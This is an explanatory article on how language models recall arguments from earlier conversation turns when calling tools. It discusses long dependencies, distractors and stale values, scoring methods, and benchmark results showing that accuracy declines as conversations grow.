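# Recalling information from early turns in multi-turn tool calling

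## How models call tools across turns, and what a long dependency is

Tool calling is the ability of a large language model to request that outside software run a function, such as a weather lookup, a database query or a hotel booking. In a long conversation, the model often needs a value from much earlier to make a request, such as a city the user mentioned in the first message or an order number a database returned ten messages ago. Researchers call this a *long dependency*. The model has to recall the value and put it into the new request. If it gets the value wrong, the software will often run anyway, on the wrong city or order.

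### Schemas, calls and results

To let a model use a tool, a developer first gives the model a *schema*, a description that includes the tool's name, purpose and parameters. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Function calling*, gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`. The tool has two required parameters: `location`, a piece of text with the description "City and country e.g. Bogotá, Colombia", and `units`, which must be either `celsius` or `fahrenheit`.

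When the model chooses to use the tool, it writes a *tool call* (or function call), a structured request that names the tool and gives a value, or *argument*, for each parameter. The developer's application, not the model, reads the call, runs the code and sends back a *tool result*, often in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values, as in `{"temperature": "25", "unit": "C"}`. The model then answers the user or makes another call. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company's model, Claude, receives only the schema and the result of a developer's own tool, never the code behind it.

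OpenAI also offers a strict mode, which makes the call fit the schema. This prevents a missing `units` or an invented third parameter, but not the wrong city, because any text is a valid `location`. Failures of recall mostly produce calls like this, which are well formed and run but concern the wrong thing.

What matters most for recall is the text that the model receives each time. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Working with messages* likewise has the developer send the full conversation every time. In the loop that Anthropic sets out for tools, each new request contains the original messages, the model's own call and the result of that call, so the input grows with every round. OpenAI also lets developers leave the history on its servers and send only an identifier, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input. (Tokens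 are the words and pieces of words in which a model reads and writes.)

Recall, then, means using text that is already in front of the model. Nothing has to survive in a memory between one turn and the next, so long as the conversation fits in the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens that the model can take in at once. OpenAI counts the model's output and its reasoning toward the same limit, and the tool schemas take up room as well. The comparison with human forgetting is a little misleading here. A person who forgets an address no longer has it, whereas a model that gets the address wrong usually has it in the input and fails to use it. (Some applications cut or summarise old turns to save room, and then the value may really be gone.)

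### Turns and steps

A *turn* is one user message together with everything the model and its tools do before the next user message. A *step* is one tool call and its result, and a turn may contain many steps. *MAGNET* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the distance in kilometres from San Francisco to San Mateo. One tool returns the distance in miles and a second converts it, so the request takes two steps. *MAGNET* calls this multi-step interaction and reserves "multi-turn" for an extended exchange with the user.

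The difference matters because a result needed within a turn is often the most recent text in the conversation, while several other requests may come between a value from an earlier turn and its use. Each request may have added its own names, dates and places to the conversation.

*ToolSandbox* (2024), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for tool use in conversation, instead counts every message from the user, the model or a tool as one turn. A single weather question then takes four turns: the question, the call, the result and the answer. The same conversation may therefore be three turns long in one paper and twelve in another.

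### The long dependency

Yin and colleagues, who looked closely at how models go wrong in multi-turn calling, named long dependency as one of three main difficulties. In their account, some turns require nested calls that the user never explicitly requests, like the conversion from miles above. Some require information from the conversation history; this is the long dependency. And some lack a tool or a value that the call needs, in which case the model should ask a clarifying question. (They went on to build training data around all three.)

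The same pair of tools can produce a short dependency or a long one. Yin and colleagues describe a user who asks for a distance and, in the same message, asks the model to set up navigation with it, so the model uses a number it has just received. They also describe a request a few rounds later for cities within a given range, for which the model has to retrieve the distance from the earlier call.

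Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025), in *LongFuncEval*, took over the term and gave it a form that one can test. They write a conversation as a sequence

$$\{u_1, llm_1, tool_1, \ldots, u_i, \ldots, u_n, llm_n\}$$

where $u$ is a user message, $llm$ an output of the model and $tool$ a tool result. Either $u_i$ or $tool_i$ contains information that the model needs in order to write the call $llm_n$ in response to $u_n$. The experimenters increase $n$ and see whether the call still comes out right. The turn at $i$ is the *source turn*, the call at $n$ is the *target call*, and the gap between them is the *distance*. What makes the design useful is that the needed fact and the final request can stay the same while the amount of other conversation grows. When Kate and colleagues ran the test, most of their six models lost accuracy.

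Neither definition specifies how far back the source turn must be. A sensible minimum is one turn between it and the turn that uses it, because otherwise a model that looks only at the previous exchange would pass.

A model can't always tell a long dependency from a missing value by reading only the last message, even though the list of three difficulties separates them. "What's the weather at the office?" is a complete request if an earlier turn says where the office is, and incomplete otherwise. The model has to search the history to find out which.

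Earlier task-oriented systems, such as booking services and voice assistants, kept an explicit record of information from previous turns. *Do you follow me?* (2022), a survey of *dialogue state tracking*, defines the dialogue state as a set of predefined slots with values, such as `book day = Friday`. At each turn the system extracts values from the dialogue, adds them to those from previous turns and uses the result to choose its next action. *Contextual Slot Carryover for Disparate Schemas* (Naik, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon, 2018) recast the task as *slot carryover*, a yes-or-no decision about whether to carry each earlier value into the current turn. *Improving Long Distance Slot Carryover in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Chen, Naik and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a user who asks for "the weather in arlington" and then "how about tomorrow", where the system has to carry Arlington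 forward. An explicit record holds only what its designers made room for. *Investigating Effect of Dialogue History in Multilingual Task Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun, Huang and Moradshahi, 2021) describes a system that recommended a restaurant and gave its address, but could not act on "reserve it" unless it also received at least four past messages, because the formal state did not properly track the system's own recommendation. By contrast, a tool-calling model that receives the whole transcript has all the earlier values, but nothing marks which ones still matter.

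### The office and the weather

Kate and colleagues built their test around small facts like this. In one setting, the user gives an office location at the start of a travel-planning conversation and later asks for something that depends on it, such as the weather there. The following example of such a conversation uses invented wording and OpenAI's `get_weather` schema.

The user begins: "I work at our office in San José, Costa Rica, and I like my temperatures in Celsius. I need a hotel in Lisbon from 14 to 17 May." The model searches for hotels, checks the rooms at one of them and reports back. The user's second message is "Can I pick up a rental car at the airport?" and the third is "What should I see near the hotel?" Each takes one tool call and gets an answer. Then comes the fourth: "What's the weather like at the office right now?" The correct call is

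```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "arguments": {"location": "San José, Costa Rica", "units": "celsius"}
}
```

Both arguments come from the first message, three turns back, because the fourth contains neither. Most of the conversation since the first message has been about Lisbon.

In the second version the user never types the location. The first message is "Pull up my staff profile, then find me a hotel in Lisbon from 14 to 17 May", and a profile tool returns

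```json
{
  "employee_id": 48213,
  "home": {"city": "Heredia", "country": "Costa Rica"},
  "office": {"city": "San José", "country": "Costa Rica"},
  "preferences": {"units": "celsius"}
}
```

The rest of the conversation and the target call are the same, but the model now has to pick the office over the home and join two fields into the "City and country" form that the schema describes. The user may not know what the record contains. In the benchmark *τ-bench* (2024), the simulated customer cannot see anything that passes between the model and its tools. Kate and colleagues tested both versions, which they call unstructured and structured, and some models that did well on one did badly on the other.

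### Five things to get right

To arrive at the correct call, the model first has to notice that an argument comes from the history at all. "The office" looks like a place, and a model that treats the latest message as complete may simply copy the phrase:

`get_weather(location="the office", units="celsius")`

Strict mode accepts this because the schema only requires text. At best, the weather service returns an error and the model tries again.

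It then has to find the source turn. Suppose it knows that it needs a place from earlier in the conversation and takes the wrong one:

`get_weather(location="Lisbon, Portugal", units="celsius")`

Lisbon is a *distractor*, material in the conversation that is irrelevant to the target call. It is the most troublesome kind because it would be a plausible argument, and it is also more recent than the right answer. In practice, this mistake is worse than the previous one because no error comes back. The user gets a forecast for the wrong city, but one they are about to visit. Naik and colleagues found that a simple rule that carried over every value from the most recent turn caught 92.5% of the values that users' requests needed, but only 17% of the values it carried over were right. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in selecting which values to use.

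Finding a turn that mentions the office is not enough if the office has moved. Suppose the user had added to the third message, "By the way, we moved the office to Cartago last week." Then the call

`get_weather(location="San José, Costa Rica", units="celsius")`

which was correct in the original conversation, is now wrong. San José has become a *stale value*: right once, and since replaced. The model has to choose the current value, which means looking past the first match to see whether anything later overrides it.

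Next, the model has to copy the value exactly. In

`get_weather(location="San José, United States", units="celsius")`

it has gone to the right turn and kept the city, but it has swapped the country for that of the San Jose in California. Place names are fairly forgiving, in that a model with some general knowledge can often repair a slip. Identifiers are not. One of the tasks in τ-bench turns on the order number `#W2890441`, and with one wrong digit that number refers to someone else's order or to nothing.

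Last, the value has to go into the right parameter, or, if there is no value, the model has to ask. Misplacement is hard to manage with `get_weather`, since `units` accepts only two words. It is easy with a tool that has two parameters of the same kind, such as the `get_distance` tool in Yin and colleagues' examples, which takes a `from_loc` and a `to_loc`. If the user asks for the distance from the airport to the office, a model can recall the office perfectly and still write

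`get_distance(from_loc="San José, Costa Rica", to_loc="the airport")`

with the route backwards (and with a second unresolved place, for good measure). Naik and colleagues met an older form of this problem. Alexa's weather service stored a city under `WeatherLocation`, its local search used `City`, and the system had to move San Francisco from one label to the other. Their model scored an F1 of 86 when the conversation stayed within one service and 72 when it crossed between services. F1 combines the share of carried values that are right with the share of needed values that the system finds. The gap probably reflects more than relabelling, since a change of service often means a change of subject too.

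As for asking, imagine that no turn had said where the office was. The right response would be a question, and the wrong one would be any guess:

`get_weather(location="London, United Kingdom", units="celsius")`

The survey of dialogue state tracking describes how older trackers recorded a special value, `none`, for any slot the user had not specified. A tool-calling model has no such record, so it has to check the whole conversation to establish that a value is missing. It also can't leave `location` blank, because the schema requires it.

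Developers can sometimes avoid all five problems by supplying the argument in code rather than having the model fill it in. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in anything the application already has. For example, if the application has an order number from an earlier menu, the refund tool should have no order-number parameter, and code should supply the number. This does not help much with a city that the user mentioned in passing, because only the transcript contains it.

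### Scoring a call

The most direct way to score a recalled argument is the AST match, which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. An abstract syntax tree (AST) breaks a piece of code into its parts. The scoring program parses the model's call and checks the function name and arguments against the accepted answers. It does not need to run anything, which is one reason the method can scale to thousands of functions. Kate and colleagues used it for their long-dependency test. Every wrong call above would fail the match, and the argument that differs gives a good clue to what happened. The match can also be too strict. "San Jose, Costa Rica", without the accent, would presumably get the user the same forecast, but it counts as an error unless the accepted answers include that spelling.

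State-based scoring instead runs the model's calls in a simulated system and compares the resulting state with the correct one. In one τ-bench task, the customer wants to return part of an order. The model succeeds if its only change to the database is the right return, with the right item and payment method, and if its messages to the customer contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It can look things up in any order. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which calls this final-state evaluation, notes that many different sequences of calls can be correct, and that a single check on the end state doesn't measure things such as efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

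State-based scoring can miss recall errors in calls that only read data. A weather lookup changes nothing in any database, so a model that looks up Lisbon instead of San José leaves the system in the same state as one that looks up the right city. Only a check on the text of the reply could tell them apart. An AST match on the first call, on the other hand, would fail a model that looks up Lisbon and then corrects the call to San José, even though it has served the user well. State-based scores are the better guide to whether the user got what they wanted, but a low score does not show that the model failed to recall anything, since it may have broken a rule or called the wrong tool.

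### Measuring distance

The distance between the office and the weather request depends on what is counted. In the first version of the conversation, it is three turns. It is four steps, because the hotel search took two calls and the car and the sights took one each. ToolSandbox counts every message, which puts the target call fifteen messages after the source. Chen and colleagues count only utterances between the user and the system, backwards from the latest user utterance, which puts the office at distance six.

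The distance in tokens can vary enormously, depending mostly on how much text the hotel search returned. Kate and colleagues note that a single tool response can in extreme cases exceed 128,000 tokens, so two conversations with the same number of turns may differ in length by a factor of a hundred or more. Kate and colleagues set the length of the whole conversation, from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, which is close to the distance when the needed fact is at the very start. When the value comes from an earlier conversation, the natural unit of distance is the session.

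Accuracy may fall with distance partly because the training data contains few long-distance examples. Chen and colleagues scored an existing carryover model on conversations with a commercial voice assistant. Its F1 was 0.88 for values one utterance back, 0.66 at two, and zero at three or more. The best overall of their own models reached 0.38 at three or more. The training data contained about 48,000 needed values at distance one but only 591 at three or more. On a public set of restaurant bookings, where needed values from far back were plentiful in training, the same existing model still scored 0.88 at six utterances or more. The restaurant task is also easier in other ways (most of the candidate values are correct), so the comparison does not settle how much of the decline came from scarce examples and how much from distance.

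## How accuracy changes as the conversation grows

The office-and-weather test in *LongFuncEval* measures recall at growing distances most directly. Average accuracy fell steeply as Kate and colleagues lengthened the conversation, but one of the six models hardly changed when the user had typed the fact in plain words. Later experiments on newer models also had mixed results. The effect of length seems to depend largely on what the model has to do besides recall the fact.

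### The test and its scores

The conversations came from ComplexFuncBench, a 2025 benchmark of multi-step tool calling by Zhong, Du and colleagues. Its tools are web services for flights, hotels, rental cars and attractions, and they return long, deeply nested JSON. Kate and colleagues picked 100 of the conversations at random and made two versions of each, adding the needed fact to the user's prose in one and to a tool's JSON in the other. They added turns to extend each version to 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 tokens, which made 200 samples at each length.

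The test covered six open-weight models (models that anyone can download). All have context windows of 128,000 tokens, so even the longest conversation fit. The prompts and the code for the AST match came from the Berkeley leaderboard. Each figure below is the percentage of calls that were correct, and the last row is the unweighted average of the six models.

| Model | JSON, 10K | JSON, 20K | JSON, 40K | JSON, 80K | Prose, 10K | Prose, 20K | Prose, 40K | Prose, 80K |
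|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitAgent-8B | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
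| ToolACE-8B | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

When the fact to be recalled was in JSON, every model was less accurate at 80,000 tokens than at 10,000. Average accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.16. ToolACE-8B fell from 0.91 to 0.29, and Granite-3.1-8B from 0.8 to 0.04. When the fact was in prose, the average fell only from 0.39 to 0.29, partly because most of the models already had low accuracy at 10,000 tokens, and both Llama models improved.

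The length at which accuracy falls sharply differs between models. ToolACE-8B lost more accuracy between 40,000 and 80,000 tokens than it had up to 40,000, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had already collapsed at 20,000 in both the JSON and prose versions. Kate and colleagues also point out that the smaller models tended to do better with JSON and the larger ones with prose. That describes the shorter conversations fairly well, but by 80,000 tokens Granite-3.1-8B did about equally badly on both, and BitAgent-8B's advantage with JSON had shrunk to four points.

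In their abstract, Kate and colleagues give the decline in this experiment as "13% and 40%". If this is a range for individual models, both ends are wrong, because Granite-3.1-8B lost 95% of its starting score with JSON and Llama-3.1-70B lost nothing with prose. The 40% is close to the 41-percentage-point fall in the JSON average. The prose average fell by 10 points, so it is unclear where the 13% comes from.

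Small differences in the table mean little because each score is based on 100 calls. Sampling error can move a score near 0.5 by about 0.10 either way, so BitAgent-8B's recovery from 0.24 to 0.28 is probably due to chance. The drops with JSON are far too large to be due to chance.

### How much of the decline is failed recall

Several scores were already poor at 10,000 tokens, which is less than a tenth of what these models can take in, so great length can't explain them. At that length, five of the six models got fewer than half of the prose calls right, and three got fewer than 40% of the JSON calls right. Kate and colleagues report no scores for conversations without the added turns, so we can't tell how often the models would have succeeded with the fact just one message back.

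A model can remember the value and still fail the match. Kate and colleagues did not break down the errors in the multi-turn test, but they did for a separate experiment with long lists of tools. The most common errors in that experiment were malformed calls, calls to the wrong function, and calls to the right function with the wrong arguments. All kinds of errors became more common as the input grew, and the weaker models produced more of the malformed calls. If models also produced malformed calls in the multi-turn test, some of the apparent forgetting came from models that had the right office but wrote the call incorrectly.

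Because the needed fact always came early in the conversation, the distance back to it grew along with the total length and the number of turns. The scores can't show which of the three lowered accuracy. Moving the fact to different places within an 80,000-token conversation would have separated the effect of distance from that of total length.

Llama-3.1-70B's results are the hardest to explain. It scored 0.96 to 0.99 with prose, which shows that it could use a fact from the far end of an 80,000-token conversation and write the call in the required format. Yet it scored only 0.38 with JSON in the shortest conversations. It doesn't seem to have had general trouble reading JSON, because in the same paper's test of tool results it had the best score of any model at its best length. It may have called the earlier tool again, which the AST match would count as an error, but this is a guess.

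The prose result shows that accuracy need not fall with distance, even in a model from 2024, but this may not hold for other tasks. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested the same Llama model on questions about documents, and its score fell by 27.7 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median drop among the 26 models compared was 10.4 points.

### Long tool results and long lists of tools

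Kate and colleagues ran two further experiments that help interpret the results. Both included GPT-4o, the paper's only closed model, which was not part of the office test. In one, they asked the models 566 questions about JSON results from five booking.com services. About half were about a single value, such as a particular car's cleanliness rating. The others required filtering or combining records, for example to find the cheapest car. To make a result longer, they added records after the relevant one, so the answer stayed in place and the question moved further from it.

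In the other experiment, the right tool was in a list of irrelevant ones that grew from about 49 tools at 8,000 tokens to about 741 at 120,000. These requests required no information from earlier turns. The table gives each model's best and worst scores. The scores for tool results cover lengths of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, and those for tool lists cover all lengths and positions for the simplest set of requests.

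| Model | Tool results, best | Worst | Tool lists, best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| ToolACE-8B | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| BitAgent-8B | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-large | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
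| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |

On tool results, GPT-4o lost 7% of its best score and Mistral-large lost 91%. Models that score nearly the same on short results can score very differently on long ones. Llama-3.1-8B went against the trend because it kept writing unrequested JSON objects on the shorter results but stopped at 80,000 tokens. Something similar may explain its odd rise from 0.10 to 0.24 in the office test.

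In results of 80,000 tokens, every model also did better when the answer was in the eighth position than when it was in the first. Kate and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards recent text. The effect was small for GPT-4o, whose scores stayed between 0.61 and 0.65, and large for Mistral-large, whose scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.26.

The tool-list test requires no recall from earlier turns, yet most models still did much worse when the lists were long. Long inputs evidently made these models worse at calling tools in general, which probably explains part of the decline in the office test. However, the type of input also matters, since choosing among hundreds of tools is harder than ignoring a long conversation about hotels. Llama-3.1-70B fell to 0.22 with long tool lists but wrote nearly perfect calls after 80,000 tokens of conversation.

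### Plain recall in very long conversations

Some experiments have found no forgetting. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model twelve facts and rules at the start of a conversation, such as a project's codename. Every later user message contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text, some of it contradicting the facts, and a request for a summary or an answer that depended on them. GPT-4o still had all twelve right when Ma and Liu stopped the run at 142 turns, and DeepSeek had all twelve right after 200. When the user tried to change the codename partway through, GPT-4o responded with the original codename and a request for clarification.

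This is weaker evidence against a decline than the turn count suggests. Ma and Liu mention that GPT-4o often restated the facts word for word in its replies. Even at turn 100, a copy could be one message back, so the model may not have had to look much further back as the conversation grew. In the office test, by contrast, the user gives the location once, and nobody has to mention it again until the weather request. The twelve facts in Ma and Liu's test also mattered at every turn, so the models never had to work out which part of the history was relevant. They also never had to put a value into a tool call.

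OpenAI's MRCR is a better test of distance. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes it as a long synthetic conversation in which the model has to retrieve one particular instance of a repeated request. The eight-needle version contains eight such instances, seven of them wrong answers. According to OpenAI figures reproduced by the coding site CodingFleet, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, 86.0% at 64,000 to 128,000 and 36.6% at 512,000 to a million. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, 83.1% and 74.0% at the same lengths.

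In September 2026 the programmer Simon Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on MRCR at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million. On this kind of recall, the decline has almost disappeared in the strongest models, at lengths many times those in *LongFuncEval*. But MRCR doesn't test whether a model can recognize that it needs information from earlier turns, as it must when a user asks "What's the weather like at the office?" The final message in MRCR contains an explicit instruction to fetch something from the history.

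### Recall in the middle of other work

Models do much worse when they have to remember something while doing a task. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a test similar to the office test, using models that operate a web browser through structured commands. They split each of 56 web tasks into two parts, with the second depending on a detail from the first. For example, the first part might be to find hotels near an airport, and the second to find restaurants near "that airport". They inserted records of unrelated tasks between the two parts until the history reached a set length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens.

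With no unrelated history, GPT-4.1 completed 44.4% of the tasks and o4-mini completed 46.2%. At 150,000 tokens, they completed 2.7% and 21.2%. Chung and colleagues left out any inserted task the user could reasonably have meant, so ambiguity doesn't explain the drop.

They also roughly separated recall from the rest of the task. The unrelated tasks left the browser on the wrong website, and they counted a retrieval as successful if the model returned to the right one. Averaged over the lengths, GPT-4.1 failed to return in 72% of runs and Claude 3.7 in 48%. The most common mistake in these runs was to continue with the latest unrelated task. When the models did find the right site, Claude 3.7 finished the task in about half of the runs and GPT-4.1 in a quarter. In one run, a model remembered to look for cruises on a particular company's site but not that they should go from Miami to the Bahamas.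 It ran a generic search and stopped.

The comparison with the clean condition somewhat overstates the effect of length. Without the unrelated history, the model presumably began the second half already on the right website. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from the extra step of navigating back. The difference between GPT-4.1 and o4-mini is harder to attribute to this step, since both models faced it, and Chung and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that reasoning models cope better.

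*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested newer models on office work with tools, such as collecting exam dates from emails and a course website into a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while the material an agent would need to read in the accounts and files grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each model did 75 runs at each length, covering five variants of 15 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 96.0% at 8,000 tokens to 34.0% at 128,000 and 14.7% at 256,000. At the same lengths, GPT-5.2 fell from 72.0% to 38.7% and then 21.3%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 64.0% to 21.3% and then 17.3%.

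Strong models' accuracy falls steeply, but much of the drop may have nothing to do with forgetting. More exams mean more work, and a run counts as a success only if the final result is right. If a model handled each exam correctly 99% of the time, however long the history, it would get a list of ten entirely right 90% of the time and a list of a hundred only 37% of the time. Zeng and colleagues also found that models often stopped looking too early. In one case, a model read the first 100 products in a shop with more than 200 and concluded that none met the criteria.

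Lost text may also have affected Claude's figures. Its runs at the 128,000-token setting averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its context window, and the test software dropped the oldest text when the window was full. GPT-5.2's runs averaged 141,000 tokens in a window of 400,000, so lost text can't account for most of its decline in accuracy.

Some errors were clearly failures to carry a value forward. One model correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Zeng and colleagues report that such distortion got worse in longer contexts, but they don't give a count.

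Models decline in different ways. *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark in which a user asks for successive changes to a web page, found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro held up fairly well in conversations that can exceed 100,000 tokens, while Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well in early turns but dropped sharply later. Even GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed forgetting, which *FronTalk* treats as a separate problem.

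Accuracy can collapse well before a conversation becomes very long. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had three older models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) track quantities such as budgets and warehouse stock over 100 turns. Şenol set the difficulty for each model and held it fixed, so later questions were no harder than earlier ones. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. When the models instead received only a correct summary of the current state and the latest message, accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher. Tracking stock is a harsher test than recalling an office, because a stock level depends on every delivery so far and one early mistake can spoil all the later answers.

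Cutting down a long history does not always help tool-calling models. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) compared several ways of trimming or rewriting the history with keeping all of it on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. With the full history, GPT-5.4 scored 68.4%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 70.2% and Kimi-K2.6 78.9%, and none of the alternatives beat those scores. Şenol's summaries were correct by construction, whereas summaries written by a model can contain errors. The τ²-bench scores are also noisy. One way of rewriting the history got GPT-5.4 to 84.2% in a single early run, but then averaged 47.4% over three runs.

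## Why a longer history makes recall harder

Researchers have offered four main explanations for the decline. A longer input leaves less attention for each token. Models use information from some positions in a conversation better than from others. The markers between turns may draw attention away from the text. Finally, a model that guesses before it has all the facts keeps building on that guess. The evidence is strongest for early guessing, at least in function calling, and this problem can appear by the second turn, even without a long history.

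### Attention and the number of tokens

The models in these experiments are transformers, networks that choose the next token by comparing the current position with every earlier token. Each comparison produces a score $s$, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The network then mixes information from all the tokens in proportion to their weights. An *attention head* is the part that does this, and a model has many heads in each of its many layers.

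Because the weights add up to 1, every extra token takes a share. Suppose that one head has to find the office, that the token for San José scores 8 points more than each of $n$ other tokens, and that those others all score the same. The weight on San José is then

$$w = \frac{e^8}{e^8 + n}$$

Since $e^8$ is about 2,981, the weight is 0.23 with 10,000 other tokens and 0.036 with 80,000. These are roughly the lengths of the shortest and longest conversations in the office test. At 80,000 tokens, the office is still in the context, but more than 96% of the head's weight is on other tokens.

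Trained models can offset this. The weight depends on the exponential of the score, so a slightly bigger gap makes up for a lot of text. To keep a weight of 0.23 at 80,000 tokens, the head needs a gap of about 10.1 instead of 8, and with a gap of 15 the weight would be 0.98. Training on long inputs can produce larger gaps, and designers can add a multiplier that raises the scores as the input grows. A model may also need only a few heads to find the value, since later layers can use their output. Llama-3.1-70B's nearly perfect prose scores in *LongFuncEval* suggest that some models offset the effect of length well.

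The example also understates the difficulty, because it gives every other token the same low score. If Lisbon scores as high as San José, it gets as much weight as 2,981 ordinary tokens. Recall could therefore be harder in a short conversation with one high-scoring distractor than in a long conversation with none.

### Position in the conversation

How well a model recalls a fact also depends on where the fact appears in the history, which dilution alone would not explain. In an experiment in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), a user supplied new documents at each turn and a model rewrote a summary with citations. After two turns, the summaries cited both batches about equally. After eight, 20% of the citations went to documents from the last turn and only 8% each to those from the second and third. Documents from the first turn were also cited more than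 those from the middle turns. The pattern was milder in stronger models, and it resembles an earlier finding that models neglect the middle of long documents.

By this pattern, a model is more likely to recall an office location from the opening message than one from turn three. But citation counts are only indirect evidence about recall. A model may cite the newest documents more because the user has just asked it to consider them.

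Distance from the question matters too. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MARS-Bench*, fed models the play-by-play record of basketball and ice hockey games over some 33 turns and asked questions along the way. When they asked about the first quarter of a game after each later quarter, most models did worse the longer they waited, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed about level. On all the questions that required retrieving an earlier event, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55% at 8 turns to 13% at 32. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 88% to 82%. (More turns also meant more events to search, so these figures combine distance with the amount of material.)

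Some researchers blame part of the recency bias on *rotary position encoding*, a common way of telling a transformer where each token is. It rotates the vectors that the network compares, by an angle that grows with position, so the score between two tokens depends on the distance $d$ between them. Each pair of coordinates contributes an amount proportional to

$$\cos(\omega d + \varphi)$$

where $\omega$ is the speed of rotation for that pair and $\varphi$ depends on the content. When two vectors are alike, the contributions all line up at distance zero and drift apart further away, so the total tends to fall.

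However, a cosine oscillates rather than simply fading, and some pairs rotate very slowly. In a typical design with 128 coordinates per head and a base constant of 10,000, the slowest pair makes a full turn in about 54,000 tokens, and its contribution has changed sign at 27,000. Raising the constant to 500,000 stretches the full turn to about 2.6 million tokens, so at 80,000 tokens the pair has rotated only 11 degrees and keeps 98% of its contribution. A trained model can use such slow pairs to match content over long distances. Recency bias could just as well come from training data in which the useful text is usually nearby, as in the voice-assistant data from the slot-carryover experiments. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations by testing finished models.

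### The markers between turns

A chat model receives a conversation with special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. Yang and colleagues suspect that these tokens take attention from the content. They gave models the same game record either in one message or over 20 turns. Most did worse over 20 turns, although the strongest, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well either way.

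In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the marker that closes a message took a notable share of the attention. The attention weight on one relevant line, about a missed three-pointer by Kevin Durant, fell from 0.000714 when the record was in one turn to 0.000519 when it was spread over ten turns and 0.000274 over twenty.

Ordinary dilution can't easily explain a 2.6-fold fall. In the worked example above, the input would have to grow to more than 2.6 times its length, and the markers alone add far less than that. The markers therefore plausibly have unusually high scores, but the model's replies in a 20-turn dialogue could also take attention.

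The bigger weakness is that Yang and colleagues only observed the attention and didn't block attention to the markers to see whether the answers improved. A head with nothing to look up may attend to a marker harmlessly, and the weight on one line in one small model is weak evidence about whether another head retrieved that line.

A translation test by Laban and Hayashi also suggests that turn markers do little harm by themselves. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a ten-sentence German document two sentences at a time, and the models translated it about as well as when given it all at once. Five turns is not many, but if breaking up a text were harmful in itself, some loss should probably have appeared. The translation didn't require combining information from different turns.

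### Early guesses that stay in the history

Laban and Hayashi tested what happens when a model does have to combine information from several turns. They took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into *shards*, short messages that each contain one piece of information. In one maths example, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. The user adds only later that Jay wants 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn.

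They compared three conditions. In the *full* condition, the model gets the original instruction in one message. In the *sharded* condition, it gets the shards over several turns. In the *concatenated* condition, it gets all the shards in one message as a bulleted list. Sharding both rewords the instruction and spreads it over several turns, and the concatenated condition separates these effects by keeping the new wording in a single message. If accuracy falls between full and concatenated, the cause is the rewording, which may have lost a detail. If it falls between concatenated and sharded, the cause must be the multi-turn conversation.

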